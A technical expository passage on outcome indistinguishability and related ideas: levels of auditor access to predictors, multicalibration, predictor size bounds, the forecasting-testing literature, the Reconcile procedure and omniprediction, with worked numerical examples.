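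The prediction of 0.5 therefore passes only while the halves stay hidden. If the hospital adds a blood test that reveals them, a distinguisher that reads the result has an advantage of 0.5, and the predictor fails. Dwork and colleagues point out that the developer can keep the old predictor and continue correcting it with the new data. Each correction brings the predictions closer to $p^*$ by at least a fixed amount, so the number of corrections stays limited however often the hospital adds to its records.

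A stricter definition would compare the probabilities themselves, by showing the distinguisher a real outcome alongside either $p^*(x)$ or $p(x)$. Dwork and colleagues show that this is too strict. Suppose a test outputs 0 with probability $|o-v|$, where $o$ is the outcome and $v$ is the probability shown, and 1 otherwise. In the population with hidden halves, it always outputs 1 when $v$ is Nature's probability, but only half the time when $v$ is 0.5. More generally, if Nature's probabilities are all close to 0 or 1, a predictor can pass this test only by being close to $p^*$, which may be impossible to learn. The test also can't be run in practice, because nobody sees $p^*$.

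### What a medical board can see

Dwork and colleagues explain the levels of access with the example of a medical board that audits a program for estimating five-year survival. The board receives patients' files, each with an outcome. The outcomes are either all real or all simulated from the program's predictions. The program passes if the board can't tell which.

With no access, the board sees only the files and the outcomes. With sample access, it also sees the program's prediction for each patient in the files. With oracle access, it can also run the program on any other patient, real or invented. For example, it might change one line of a file and see how the prediction changes. With code access, it can read the program's code.

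Seeing the predictions already makes a large difference. The earlier predictor gives 1 to a random half of people and 0 to the rest when everyone's chance is one half. At the first level, a board with limited computing power may have no way to find the patients who received a 1. At the second, it can output 1 whenever the prediction is 1 and the patient survived. It then outputs 1 for a quarter of patients when outcomes are real and for half when they are simulated, so its advantage is 0.25.

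Each level includes the ones below it, provided the board has enough computing power to run the predictor's code. A board with sample access can ignore the predictions, a board with oracle access can request the prediction for the patient in the file, and a board with the code can run it to answer its own queries.

### From groups to distinguishers and back

The first level is equivalent to multiaccuracy. To see why, take any group $S$ and define a distinguisher that outputs 1 when $x$ is in $S$ and the outcome is 1. With real outcomes, it outputs 1 with probability $\Pr[x\in S]$ times the average of $p^*$ in the group. With simulated outcomes, the average of $p$ takes the place of the average of $p^*$. Therefore

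$$\text{advantage}=\Pr[x\in S]\times\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[\,p^*(x)-p(x)\mid x\in S\,]\,\bigr|.$$

The second factor is the gap that multiaccuracy limits, so small groups need a small $\varepsilon$.

In the other direction, a distinguisher defines a "yes" group, the cases on which it outputs 1 if the outcome is yes, and a "no" group, the cases on which it outputs 1 if the outcome is no. Suppose the outcome is survival, and a distinguisher outputs 1 for patients over 60 who died and for younger patients who survived. Its "yes" group is the younger patients and its "no" group is the patients over 60. Suppose also that 40% of patients are over 60, with an average prediction of 0.6 and a true survival rate of 0.5, and that the younger patients have an average prediction of 0.8 and a true rate of 0.85. The distinguisher outputs 1 on 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.85 = 71% of real outcomes and on 0.4 × 0.4 +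 0.6 × 0.8 = 64% of simulated ones. Its advantage of 0.07 is the sum of the two groups' gaps between prediction and true rate, weighted by group size, 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.05.

The weighted gaps can also cancel, so their sum is only an upper bound on the advantage. If both gaps are at most $\varepsilon/2$, the advantage is at most $\varepsilon$. Deciding whether a case belongs to one of these groups takes no more computation than running the distinguisher on it, so simple distinguishers correspond to simple groups.

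At the second level, the distinguisher can also use the score, and the same translation gives multicalibration. For each group $S$ and score bucket, one distinguisher outputs 1 when $x$ is in $S$, the score is in the bucket and the outcome is yes. Its advantage is the share of the population in both $S$ and the bucket, multiplied by the calibration gap there. With $m$ buckets, the smallest such set that multicalibration checks contains a fraction $\alpha\gamma/m$ of the population, where $\alpha$ is the largest calibration gap allowed and $\gamma$ is the smallest group's share of the population. Keeping the gap there within $\alpha$ requires an advantage of at most $\alpha^2\gamma/m$, which is one in ten thousand with ten buckets and $\alpha=\gamma=0.1$.

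In the other direction, each distinguisher gives one group for every combination of an outcome and a score bucket. Dwork and colleagues prove that multicalibration with an error of $\varepsilon/4$ on these groups limits the distinguisher's advantage to $\varepsilon$. The factor of 4 arises because, for each of the two outcomes, the buckets that multicalibration checks can contribute an error of up to $\varepsilon/4$, and the small buckets it skips can contribute another $\varepsilon/4$.

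Calibrated multiaccuracy is a useful compromise between these levels. It requires a predictor to be multiaccurate on the groups and calibrated over the whole population, but not calibrated inside each group. A distinguisher may therefore use the details of the case or the score, but not both together. *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) uses calibrated multiaccuracy to analyse how well a program of limited size can distinguish two sources of data. An earlier analysis needed multicalibration, and the leading term of its bound on program size grew as $1/\varepsilon^6$. With calibrated multiaccuracy, that term grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$.

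### How large the predictor has to be

A predictor that had to copy Nature exactly might be too large to build, because Nature may be extremely complicated. Dwork and colleagues prove that at every level there is a predictor that passes and whose size doesn't depend on how complicated Nature is. They measure size by the number of elementary logic gates in a circuit. Let $s$ be the size of the largest distinguisher, $d$ the number of bits that describe a case, and $q$ the number of queries a distinguisher can make.

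| Level | What the distinguisher receives | Size of a predictor that passes |
|---|---|---|
| No access | Case and outcome | $O(s/\varepsilon^2)$ |
| Sample access | Also the prediction for that case | $O(s/\varepsilon^2)$ |
| Oracle access | Also the answers to $q$ queries about any cases | $s\cdot q^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ |
| Code access | Also the predictor's code | $d^{\,2^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}}$ |

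The last row assumes that the size of the distinguishers is at most a fixed power of $d$ plus the length of the code.

All four bounds come from a version of the patching algorithm that corrects the predictions with distinguishers instead of groups. If a distinguisher has a signed advantage $\Delta$ with absolute value greater than $\varepsilon$, the algorithm adds $\Delta\,\delta_A(x)/2$ to each prediction, which lowers the average squared distance from $p^*$ by at least $3\Delta^2/4$. The algorithm starts by predicting 0.5 for every case, so that distance is initially at most 0.25 and there can be at most $1/(3\varepsilon^2)$ rounds, or 33 when $\varepsilon=0.1$. This limit is the same at every level, and the differences in circuit size come from what each round adds to the circuit.

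At the two lower levels, each round adds two copies of a distinguisher to the predictor's circuit, one for each possible outcome, plus a little arithmetic. If the distinguisher takes the current prediction as input, the circuit has already computed it. The circuit therefore grows by at most about $3s$ per round, where $s$ is the size of the largest distinguisher. After 33 rounds, the predictor is at most about 100 times as large as that distinguisher.

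With oracle access, the distinguisher may query the current predictor about $q$ other cases. The new circuit has to answer those queries itself, so it needs a copy of the old predictor for each one. If $s_t$ is the size after $t$ rounds, then

$$s_{t+1}\le 3s+(2q+1)\,s_t.$$

With ten queries, the circuit can become about 21 times as large in every round. After 33 rounds, it could be more than $10^{43}$ times its original size. A program could store the old predictor once instead of copying it, but would still have to run it for every query, so the program's running time could grow in the same way.

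Code access is worse because the distinguishers can grow with the code they read. If a distinguisher's size can be a fixed power of the predictor's size, each round raises the predictor's size to some power instead of multiplying it. If each round squared it, a predictor with 1,000 gates would have a million after one round, a trillion after two and $10^{3072}$ after ten. Most of this growth comes from how much computing the distinguisher can do with the code. If the distinguisher's size grows only roughly as the square root of the code's length, the bound falls to $O(s/\varepsilon^4)$.

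The algorithm needs about the same amount of data at every level of access, so data doesn't explain why the upper levels are more demanding. With new data for each round, it needs about $\log|\mathcal{A}|/\varepsilon^4$ outcomes. For a million distinguishers and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is about 140,000, ignoring constants.

### An older theorem and a recent one

The bound at the first level has a precursor in the complexity-theoretic regularity lemma, which Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan proved in 2009. As Dwork and Tankala restate it, any function whose values are probabilities, however complicated, has a simple substitute that distinguishers of size $s$ cannot tell apart from it with an advantage above $\varepsilon$. The substitute adds up fewer than $2/\varepsilon^2$ distinguishers, with weights of equal size, some of them negative, and cuts the total off at 0 and 1. This is outcome indistinguishability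 without access to the predictor, although the term was introduced about a decade later.

The lemma generalises a theorem about networks that Szemerédi proved in 1975. Any large, dense network can be divided into a limited number of parts so that the connections between most pairs of parts look random. Both theorems replace a complicated object with a simple description and randomness. Similarly, an outcome-indistinguishable predictor may replace complicated deterministic laws with a simple random model. Cryptographers usually do the reverse, as when they use a pseudorandom generator to replace true randomness with a simple deterministic program.

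In the regularity lemma, the substitute is larger than the distinguishers it has to pass. Theorists had argued that this was unavoidable. For any maximum size of the substitute, there is a function slightly too complicated for any circuit of that size to approximate. If that function determines the outcomes, a somewhat larger distinguisher can compute it and compare it with each outcome, so every substitute of the permitted size fails.

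Dwork and Tankala get around this by choosing the substitute's size after seeing the function, because a function that defeats every substitute of one size can still have a larger substitute that works. They call the result a supersimulator, and it passes distinguishers much larger than itself. The proof starts with a small substitute. If a much larger distinguisher has an advantage above $\varepsilon$, they add it to the substitute, which makes the substitute much larger too, and then look for a distinguisher that is much larger again. Each addition reduces the squared error by at least a fixed amount, so the process has to stop. When it stops, even distinguishers much larger than the current substitute have an advantage of at most $\varepsilon$.

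This result was implicit in the theorem on code access, since a distinguisher that reads a predictor's code generally has to be larger than the predictor. It means a predictor can pass tests by programs whose size is the hundredth power of its own, even when no program of its size can approximate $p^*$. The guarantee is mainly of theoretical interest. For the hundredth power and an advantage of 0.1, Dwork and Tankala give an illustrative upper limit on the predictor's size of $n^{10^{300}}$, where $n$ is the number of bits in a case.

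### Tests that use the predictor's own answers

The enormous predictor sizes at the upper levels are only upper bounds, but Dwork and colleagues give evidence that some of the growth is unavoidable once distinguishers can query the predictor. In their construction, a distinguisher that uses little computation can check answers it could not compute alone, because it can ask the predictor easier questions.

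"Outcome Indistinguishability" uses the problem of counting cliques. A clique is a set of points in a network that are all connected to each other, such as five people who all know one another. Checking every set of $k$ points in a network of $n$ takes about $n^k$ steps. Faster methods exist, but researchers believe the exponent of $n$ must grow with $k$.

Counting larger cliques is easy if someone else can count slightly smaller ones. Every four-person clique that includes Ann consists of Ann and three of her acquaintances who all know each other. So we can count four-person cliques by adding up the number of three-person cliques among each person's acquaintances and dividing by four, because the sum includes every four-person clique once for each member. If five people all know one another, each person's four acquaintances contain four three-person cliques, and 5 × 4 / 4 gives the correct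 total of five.

In the construction, a case consists of a network and a clique size, and the outcome is a yes-or-no fact about the number of cliques of that size, such as whether a particular selection of the count's binary digits contains an odd number of ones. The outcomes are certain, as in the population with hidden halves. The first distinguisher checks only the easiest outcomes, which it can compute by itself. A predictor that gives 0.5 to every case fails this test.

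Any predictor that passes must therefore be right about the easiest cases most of the time. The second distinguisher can then query the predictor about the smaller cliques, use the answers to compute the larger count, and compare the result with the outcome. A predictor that also passes this test must be right about the second size, so the third distinguisher can use its answers there, and so on up to cliques of size $k$.

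A predictor can pass, however, while being wrong about a few networks, and a distinguisher might query exactly those. Dwork and colleagues handle this with a method from Goldreich and Rothblum, which computes the answer for any particular network from the predictor's answers on several random ones. The final answer is probably right even if the predictor is wrong on a modest fraction of random networks.

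Each distinguisher takes about $n^3$ steps and makes about $n$ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors, however large the cliques are. But the predictor has to solve the hardest counting problem in the collection, which takes about $n^{ck}$ steps for some constant $c$ if the belief about clique counting is right. So for large $k$, passing the tests takes far more computation than running them, and in this example it is about as hard as computing $p^*$.

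The proof requires the advantage to be at most $1/(100k)$. For cliques of size ten, that is 0.001, so the theorem has little bearing on a regulator who would accept an advantage of 0.1. There is also a gap between what Dwork and colleagues can build and what they can rule out, because the exponent of $n$ grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ in the upper bound but only as $1/\varepsilon$ in the lower bound. They also prove hardness from a weaker assumption, that some problems solvable with a modest amount of memory have no fast randomised algorithm. But this result applies only to a much smaller advantage, and its cases may take exponential time to generate.

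### What this means for auditors

Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors should be able to query prediction programs, such as the risk assessments that many American courts use, and not just see their past predictions.

At the second level, where tests use only records (cases with their outcomes and predictions), some predictor of modest size passes every test within a given limit on computation. In the clique example, if the cliques are large enough, no predictor of that size passes every test that uses queries within the same limit. So there is a predictor that no auditor with only records could fault, but that an auditor with query access could fault using no more computation.

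For queries to add much, the auditor must be able to choose them after seeing a case. Suppose instead that the auditor queries the program in advance, keeps ten bits of notes, and loses access before opening the records. For each of the 1,024 possible sets of notes, we can write a distinguisher that has those notes built in and uses only the records. A program that passes all of these also passes the auditor's test, so querying in advance adds little if the set of tests on records is broad enough to include them.

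The argument also relies on the difficulty of counting cliques and on a population designed for the proof. It doesn't establish how often queries would reveal errors in hospital or court data, where the cases may not be related in such a helpful way. It also treats the predictor as a fixed function. If a company gave auditors a different version from the one that courts use, or changed the program after the audit, the answers would reveal nothing about the predictions courts receive.

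An auditor may also want to use queries to look for unfair treatment, which this definition does not itself cover. If the risk score rises when the auditor changes only the defendant's race in a file, that may be strong evidence of unfair treatment. But a test that only reports this change has an advantage of zero, because it gives the same result whether the outcome is yes or no. The change contributes to an advantage only if the auditor can use it to find cases where the scores disagree with the outcomes.

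Auditors who have only records can still run useful tests, and they don't have to write the distinguishers by hand. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) trains a distinguisher on cases set aside for training and tests whether it can separate real outcomes from simulated ones. A clear separation is evidence against the predictor. If the distinguisher can't separate them, a better one still might.

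## What passing the tests shows about a forecaster

A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass a calibration test and many stricter tests. Statisticians and economists showed this from the 1980s onwards by studying a forecaster who gives a chance of rain every evening and learns the next day whether it rained. Their results seem to be a problem for outcome indistinguishability, which also judges predictions only by comparing them with outcomes.

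### How an ignorant forecaster can pass

Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a coherent forecaster assigns probability one to being calibrated in the long run. A forecaster is coherent if its probabilities all follow from one initial set of beliefs about every possible sequence of wet and dry days.

The theorem assumes that the forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast. Suppose someone believes that a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and thinks the two equally likely. If she never sees a result, she forecasts 50% for every toss, although she knows the frequency will be 90% or 10%. If she sees the results, her forecasts soon settle near the true frequency.

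Dawid thought his theorem was a problem for coherence. Real forecasters are often miscalibrated, but a coherent forecaster assigns zero probability to being miscalibrated itself.

Oakes (1985) showed that no set of initial beliefs guarantees calibration on every sequence of outcomes. Suppose it rains on every day with a forecast below 0.5 and on no other day. Every forecast is then off by at least 0.5. A sequence like this can be constructed for any forecaster whose forecasts can be worked out in advance.

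Foster and Vohra (1998) got around the problem by letting the forecaster choose numbers at random. Roth and colleagues describe the algorithm as producing calibrated forecasts even if an opponent who knows the algorithm picks the weather, provided the opponent picks before seeing that day's random choice. *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* points out that randomising makes no difference if Nature can respond to the number announced.

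A simple scheme of this kind allows only forecasts in tenths and, for each one, keeps a tally of how many more rainy days there have been than the forecasts implied. Suppose the tally is 4 for 0.3 and −4 for 0.4. Tonight the forecaster tosses a fair coin to choose between 0.3 and 0.4. If it rains, either the tally for 0.3 worsens from 4 to 4.7 or the tally for 0.4 improves from −4 to −3.4, depending on the toss. If it stays dry, the tallies move the other way. The sum of the squared tallies, now 32, rises on average by 0.8 if it rains and 0.5 if it doesn't, so the opponent gains little from either choice. Over many days the calibration error falls to a tenth or less, even though the forecaster uses only these tallies and no observations of current weather conditions.

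Sandroni (2003) proved a theorem that covers far more than calibration. In the version that Dwork and colleagues give, it applies to any test of a record of forecasts and outcomes. A record is natural if each outcome was drawn at random with the announced probability. If every natural record has at least a given chance of passing the test, say 95%, then some forecasting method that uses no knowledge of the weather has at least the same chance on every sequence of weather. The forecaster has to know the test in advance, and the proof shows that the method exists without saying how to compute it.

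Vovk and Shafer (2005) used von Neumann's minimax theorem to derive a similar result for any given set of tests. Under suitable conditions, when one player's gain is the other's loss, a player who can randomise does as well by committing to a strategy first as by responding to the opponent's. Here the opponent is Nature, which wins if the forecaster fails. If Nature had to reveal its laws first, the forecaster could announce the true probabilities and pass. Some randomised strategy therefore does just as well even if the forecaster commits to it before learning anything about Nature.

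In a 2008 paper, Olszewski and Sandroni showed that an ignorant forecaster can pass any test that rarely rejects true forecasts and whose verdicts depend only on the forecasts and outcomes so far. Some tests don't have this weakness, but they require the forecaster to supply a fuller theory, including what they would predict after weather that hasn't happened yet. A nightly forecast doesn't contain this information.

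### Does a pass show any knowledge?

A sceptic can turn these theorems into an argument:

1. A fair test must usually pass a forecaster who announces the true probabilities, whatever they are.
2. For any fair test of a running record, some method that uses no knowledge of the weather passes about as often.
3. If forecasters without knowledge pass as often as forecasters with it, a pass is no evidence of knowledge.
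4. So passing a fair test is no evidence that a forecaster knows anything about the weather.

The theorems show that a forecaster who knows nothing about the subject can pass by using a suitable method, at least when the test looks only at the record so far. But most ignorant forecasters don't use such a method. Someone who announces a 90% chance of rain every night in a desert, for example, will fail. Passing is therefore still some evidence of knowledge, unless the forecaster may have designed a method to beat the test.

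The argument largely carries over to outcome indistinguishability. Each case there comes with a description, so a distinguisher can single out groups such as patients over 60 or days with low pressure, but this alone doesn't help much. Roth and colleagues cite algorithms that stay multicalibrated against arbitrary sequences of outcomes, so an ignorant forecaster can pass tests on such groups too.

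Dwork and colleagues emphasise the difference between a test and a distinguisher. A forecaster aims to pass a test, and only has to do as well on it as the worst-performing Nature imaginable. A distinguisher's output is neither good nor bad, and the distinguisher has to give each output at the same rate on outcomes drawn from the predictor as on outcomes from the actual Nature.

One example is a distinguisher that estimates how often the outcome is yes in each of two groups, and outputs 0 with a probability equal to the difference. Suppose the true rates are both 0.6, but a predictor gives one group 0.8 and the other 0.4. The distinguisher outputs 1 every time on real outcomes and about 60% of the time on simulated ones, so it can tell them apart. Sandroni's theorem gives no useful guarantee here, because the distinguisher would always output 0 in a possible world where everyone in one group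 turns out yes and everyone in the other turns out no.

However, this difference can't fully answer the sceptic. Ignorant forecasters can pass calibration tests, and when distinguishers see only a case, its outcome and its prediction, outcome indistinguishability is equivalent to multicalibration, which is a collection of such tests.

The more important difference is that the predictor is a fixed function, checked on new draws from the same distribution. Suppose a population consists of 20 equal groups, and a separate fair coin toss sets the true rate in each to either 0.2 or 0.8. For each group, a distinguisher outputs 1 when a case belongs to the group and its outcome is yes. If its advantage is at most 0.01, the average prediction in the group is within 0.2 of the true rate. No number is that close to both 0.2 and 0.8, so someone who has seen no outcomes has at most a one-half chance of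 passing in each group, and at most about a one-in-a-million chance of passing in all 20.

A learning algorithm also starts with no knowledge, but it passes here because it has learned 20 frequencies from data. Those frequencies are informative about future cases if the distribution stays fixed. In the rain game, past frequencies may not be informative about future days, because the opponent can change the weather tomorrow.

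Much of the sceptic's case still holds. Passing these 20 tests shows knowledge of 20 averages, but not of why the groups differ. The original argument applies in full if an auditor grades a running record and the predictor received each outcome before making the next prediction.

### Asking for the true probabilities

One response to the sceptic would be to adopt the stricter definition from the previous section, which compares the predictor's probabilities with Nature's directly. Dwork and colleagues call it prediction indistinguishability:

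$$\bigl|\Pr[A(x,o,p^*(x))=1]-\Pr[A(x,o,p(x))=1]\bigr|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } A \text{ in } \mathcal{A}.$$

Take the earlier test that outputs 0 with probability $|o-v|$, where $v$ is the probability shown. Averaging over outcomes gives the difference between its two output rates:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(p^*(x)-p(x))(2p^*(x)-1)\bigr].$$

If every $p^*(x)$ is 0 or 1, this difference is exactly the average distance between $p$ and $p^*$. Dwork and colleagues prove that if $p^*$ is within $\tau$ of certainty on average, a predictor that passes must be within $4\tau+\varepsilon$ of $p^*$ on average. If $\tau$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.01, that bound is 0.05. But if every $p^*(x)$ is one half, the difference is zero for every predictor, so this test would pass even a predictor that outputs 0 or 1 at random.

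Squaring removes the exception. If the test outputs 0 with probability $(o-v)^2$, its advantage is the difference between two Brier scores:

$$\mathbb{E}[(o-p(x))^2]-\mathbb{E}[(o-p^*(x))^2]=\mathbb{E}[(p(x)-p^*(x))^2].$$

This is the average squared distance from $p^*$, whatever Nature is like. So a single simple test is enough to make prediction indistinguishability require finding $p^*$, which no efficient predictor can do if a cipher determines the outcomes.

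Passing tests from the forecasting literature doesn't guarantee this closeness, because nearly every natural record passes them. Dwork and colleagues consider distinguishers that output 1 with nearly the same probability on every natural record, whatever probabilities it contains. For these distinguishers, prediction and outcome indistinguishability are equivalent, up to a factor of three in $\varepsilon$. Such a test checks only whether the outcomes look like draws from the stated probabilities, and many different sets of probabilities can pass.

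### When two passing predictors disagree about one person

Suppose two predictors pass the same tests, but one gives a patient, Ana, a 0.7 chance of surviving and the other gives her 0.4. More tests would guarantee agreement only in the very long run. Dawid proved in 1985 that two forecasters who are calibrated on every computable subset of days must eventually agree, but Roth and colleagues note that they can still differ substantially on any finite set of data.

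A disagreement can be checked against data if it affects many cases. If one forecaster puts the chance of rain at 0.3 and another puts it at 0.7 on the same thousand days, the frequency of rain can't match both. Feinberg and Stewart (2008) used this idea in a test called cross-calibration, which checks the frequency separately for each pair of probabilities the two forecasters announce. Comparative tests like this can distinguish a forecaster who knows the true probabilities from one who doesn't. By Sandroni's theorem, no test of a single forecaster can do this if forecasters who know the true probabilities reliably pass it.

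Roth and colleagues turn the idea into a procedure called Reconcile. It takes two predictors and new data that trained neither of them:

1. Find the cases on which the predictions differ by more than $\varepsilon$. Stop if these make up less than a share $\alpha$ of the population.
2. Divide them into the cases where the first predictor is higher and those where the second is.
3. In each part, compare both average predictions with the fraction of outcomes that were yes. Choose the part and the predictor with the largest error, weighting the squared gap by the size of the part.
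4. Add the gap to that predictor's scores throughout the part, then start again.

At least one of the parts contains a share $\alpha/2$ of the population, and the average predictions there differ by more than $\varepsilon$, so at least one predictor is off by $\varepsilon/2$ or more. Correcting an error of that size lowers squared error by at least $(\alpha/2)(\varepsilon/2)^2=\alpha\varepsilon^2/8$. Rounding the correction may cost half of this. If the predictors start with Brier scores $B_1$ and $B_2$, the number of rounds is at most

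$$\frac{16\,(B_1+B_2)}{\alpha\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $\alpha=\varepsilon=0.1$ and Brier scores of 0.2, this comes to 6,400 rounds. The number of outcomes needed grows as $1/(\alpha^3\varepsilon^2)$, which is 100,000 here, ignoring constants and logarithms. Estimating the frequency to the same precision in one group that makes up a tenth of the population takes about 1,000 outcomes. Neither figure depends on how complicated the predictors are.

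Suppose Ana is one of 200 patients, out of 1,000, to whom one predictor gives a 0.7 chance of survival and the other gives 0.4. Half of the 200 survive, so Reconcile lowers the 0.7 to 0.5. Each correction reduces error, but the procedure stops once the predictors agree, and Roth and colleagues say explicitly that they guarantee agreement and not truth. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the predictors now count as agreeing, although 0.4 is still too low on average.

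The parties also have to accept the corrected predictor. A hospital may insist on a simple scorecard that nurses can add up by hand, and correcting the scorecard may make it too complicated for that. Roth and colleagues argue that persistent disagreement between equally accurate models comes from restrictions like this.

Roth and colleagues also consider Kasey, who belongs to the 1% of people about whom the predictors still disagree. They suggest sending such cases to a panel of experts, or using whichever prediction favours the person, which is practical because there are few of them. But these people may not be a random sample of the population. Two reconciled predictors can give estimates that differ by up to $\alpha/\mu+\varepsilon$ for a group that makes up a share $\mu$ of the population. If that share is no larger than $\alpha$, the bound exceeds 1 and places no limit on the disagreement,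 so everyone with a rare disease could be in Kasey's position.

Writers who doubt that individual probabilities exist have a deeper objection. *The calibration question* (1984) argues that long-run frequencies are irrelevant to evaluating the probability of any particular event, and treats calibration as a feature of a person's whole body of opinion. On this view, agreement on 0.5 for Ana shows that two bodies of opinion have become alike, but no fact about Ana makes 0.5 correct. Roth and colleagues can accept most of this, because their procedure works even if every true "probability" is 0 or 1. They claim only that people who share the data and are willing to correct their models will end up agreeing about almost everyone.

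Roth and Tolbert (2025) make the same distinction in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*. They argue that making predictions about many people reduces the reference class problem, but that statistical tools can't solve it for a single person. The reduction may satisfy an insurer with a million customers, but it is less useful to a doctor accused of negligence over one patient. Jessica Hullman, discussing calibration on a statistics blog in 2024, thinks the calibration literature misses cases like the doctor's.

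### When richer descriptions arrive

A predictor that has passed the tests can fail when new information is added to the records, as with the blood test in the previous section. This can happen even if the new information doesn't determine anyone's outcome. Suppose a hospital's predictor gives every patient in a population a 0.7 chance of survival and passes every test that uses the existing records. The hospital then starts recording who smokes. Half of the patients smoke, and 50% of smokers survive, compared with 90% of non-smokers. A distinguisher that outputs 1 only for non-smokers who survived outputs 1 on 45% of real records and 35% of simulated ones. Its advantage is 0.10, so the predictor now fails.

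The original pass was correct, because the tests it concerned could read only the old files. Dwork and colleagues point out that a description can identify each person uniquely and still lack the relevant facts. For example, a genome identifies almost everyone uniquely but doesn't determine whether they will repay a loan. In other cases the facts are present, but working out what they imply takes too much computation.

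The developer doesn't need to start again, because the correction procedure from the previous section can continue from the old predictor. The procedure's limit on corrections applies to the total across all additions to the files.

Reconcile uses new information by comparing the old model with a second model that includes it. A model that uses smoking status differs from the old one by 0.2 on every patient, and the outcomes show that the old model's predictions are wrong for both smokers and non-smokers. If both models had predicted 0.7 for every patient, Reconcile would have found no disagreement to correct, however wrong they were about smokers.

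In outcome indistinguishability, distinguishers receive only the description that the predictor receives. A doctor who has met the patient may know things that aren't in the records, and so could have grounds to reject a prediction that has passed every test on those records.

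## Omniprediction, or one set of probabilities for many decisions

Most people read a forecast to decide something. Suppose Mia and Tom see the same rain forecast every morning. Carrying an umbrella is a loss of 1 for each of them. Getting wet is a loss of 5 for Mia, because she wears a suit, and 2 for Tom. If the chance of rain is $v$, going without an umbrella gives Mia an average loss of $5v$ and Tom $2v$. So Mia should carry one when $v$ is above 1/5, and Tom when it is above 1/2. At a forecast of 0.3, only Mia should take an umbrella.

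People differ in how much they mind getting wet or carrying an umbrella, so a forecaster who announced only "take an umbrella" or "leave it" would have to choose whose preferences to use. A probability of rain lets each person apply their own threshold. Omniprediction requires everyone in a stated family of users to do nearly as well this way, on average, as they would with a decision rule made specially for them.

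### Losses, decision rules and the definition

A loss function $\ell(o,t)$ gives the cost of taking action $t$ when the outcome is $o$. Let $t$ be 1 for carrying the umbrella and 0 for leaving it, with values in between for carrying it with that probability. Mia's loss is then $t+5o(1-t)$, and Tom's has a 2 in place of the 5. The decision rule for a loss picks the action that would be cheapest on average if $v$ were the true probability:

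$$k_\ell(v)=\arg\min_t\ \bigl\{\,v\,\ell(1,t)+(1-v)\,\ell(0,t)\,\bigr\}.$$

For squared error, the best action is to announce $v$. For absolute error, it is to announce 1 if $v$ is at least one half and 0 otherwise. Users need only the forecast and their own loss function to apply the rule, not any data.

Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, compare people who use such rules with a benchmark class $\mathcal{C}$ of rival rules. A rival $c$ can look at the whole description of a case before it outputs an action. A predictor $p$ is an omnipredictor for a family of losses $\mathcal{L}$ and a benchmark class $\mathcal{C}$, up to an error $\varepsilon$, if

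$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(o,k_\ell(p(x)))\bigr]\le \min_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(o,c(x))\bigr]+\varepsilon\quad\text{for every }\ell\text{ in }\mathcal{L}.$$

The left side uses the same predictor for every loss, while the right side may use a different rival for each.

Nature's probabilities $p^*$ meet this definition with no error for any losses and rivals, but in general nobody can learn them. Training a program for one user and adjusting its output for another can fail badly. *Omnipredictors* gives an example with two measurements, $x_1$ and $x_2$, in which the chance of a yes is $x_1/(x_1+x_2)$. If yes means rain, Tom should carry an umbrella when $x_1$ is larger than $x_2$, so a program trained for him might score days by $x_1-x_2$. It would give the same score, −0.4, to a day with measurements 0.1 and 0.5 and a day with 0.6 and 1, although the chance of rain is 17% on the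 first and 37.5% on the second. Mia therefore needs an umbrella only on the second day, but no adjustment of the score can separate the two days because their scores are equal.

### Multicalibration is enough for convex losses

The main theorem of Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues is that a predictor multicalibrated for $\mathcal{C}$ is an omnipredictor against $\mathcal{C}$ for a broad family of losses. The losses must be convex, meaning that the loss of an average action is never higher than the average loss of the actions. They must also be Lipschitz, meaning that changing the action by some amount changes the loss by at most $B$ times that amount. For Mia, $B$ is 4, because an umbrella raises her loss by 1 on a dry day and lowers it by 4 on a wet one. For Tom, $B$ is 1.

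Because rivals can output any number, the theorem uses a version of multicalibration based on covariance:

$$\mathbb{E}_{v}\,\Bigl|\,\mathrm{Cov}\bigl[c(x),\,o\mid p(x)=v\bigr]\Bigr|\le\alpha\quad\text{for every } c \text{ in } \mathcal{C}.$$

The theorem requires the predictor to be perfectly calibrated and a rival's output to be nearly uncorrelated with the outcome among cases with the same score. If the rival's output $c$ marks membership of a group, its covariance with the outcome is the group's share of the cases at that score multiplied by the group's calibration gap, which matches the population-weighted error used earlier. Under the theorem's two conditions, the omniprediction error is at most $2\alpha B$. With $\alpha=0.01$, that is 0.08 per day for Mia and 0.02 for Tom.

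The umbrella example shows why this works. Suppose the forecast is 0.3 on 100 days, and it rains on 30 of them. A rival rule uses the clouds to choose 40 of those days for carrying an umbrella. If the forecasts are perfectly multicalibrated, it rains on 12 of those 40 days and on 18 of the other 60. Mia's total loss would be 40 + 18 × 5 = 130 if she followed the rival rule, but 100 if she carried an umbrella every day. Tom's would be 40 + 18 × 2 = 76 if he followed it, but 60 if he never carried one. On these days, the rival rule does no better than carrying an umbrella on a random 40% of them.

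If it had rained on 28 of the 40 days, the rival would have cost Mia 40 + 2 × 5 = 50, less than the forecast. But then it would have rained on 70% of the rival's umbrella days instead of 30%, so the forecasts would not have been multicalibrated.

The general proof takes one score $v$ at a time:

1. Let $a_1$ be the rival's average action on the cases that turn out yes, and $a_0$ its average on those that turn out no. Replace each of the rival's actions with the average for its outcome. Because the loss is convex, this can't raise the rival's loss.
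2. Let $a$ be the rival's average action over all cases with this score. If the covariance is $\alpha_v$ in size, then $|a_1-a|$ multiplied by the fraction of yes cases is exactly $\alpha_v$, and so is $|a_0-a|$ multiplied by the fraction of no cases. Replacing both averages with $a$ therefore raises the loss by at most $2B\alpha_v$.
3. The rival now takes the same action in every case, and a fraction $v$ of the cases turn out yes. By definition, no single action does better here than $k_\ell(v)$.

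So the user's loss at this score exceeds the rival's by at most $2B\alpha_v$, and averaging over the scores gives $2\alpha B$.

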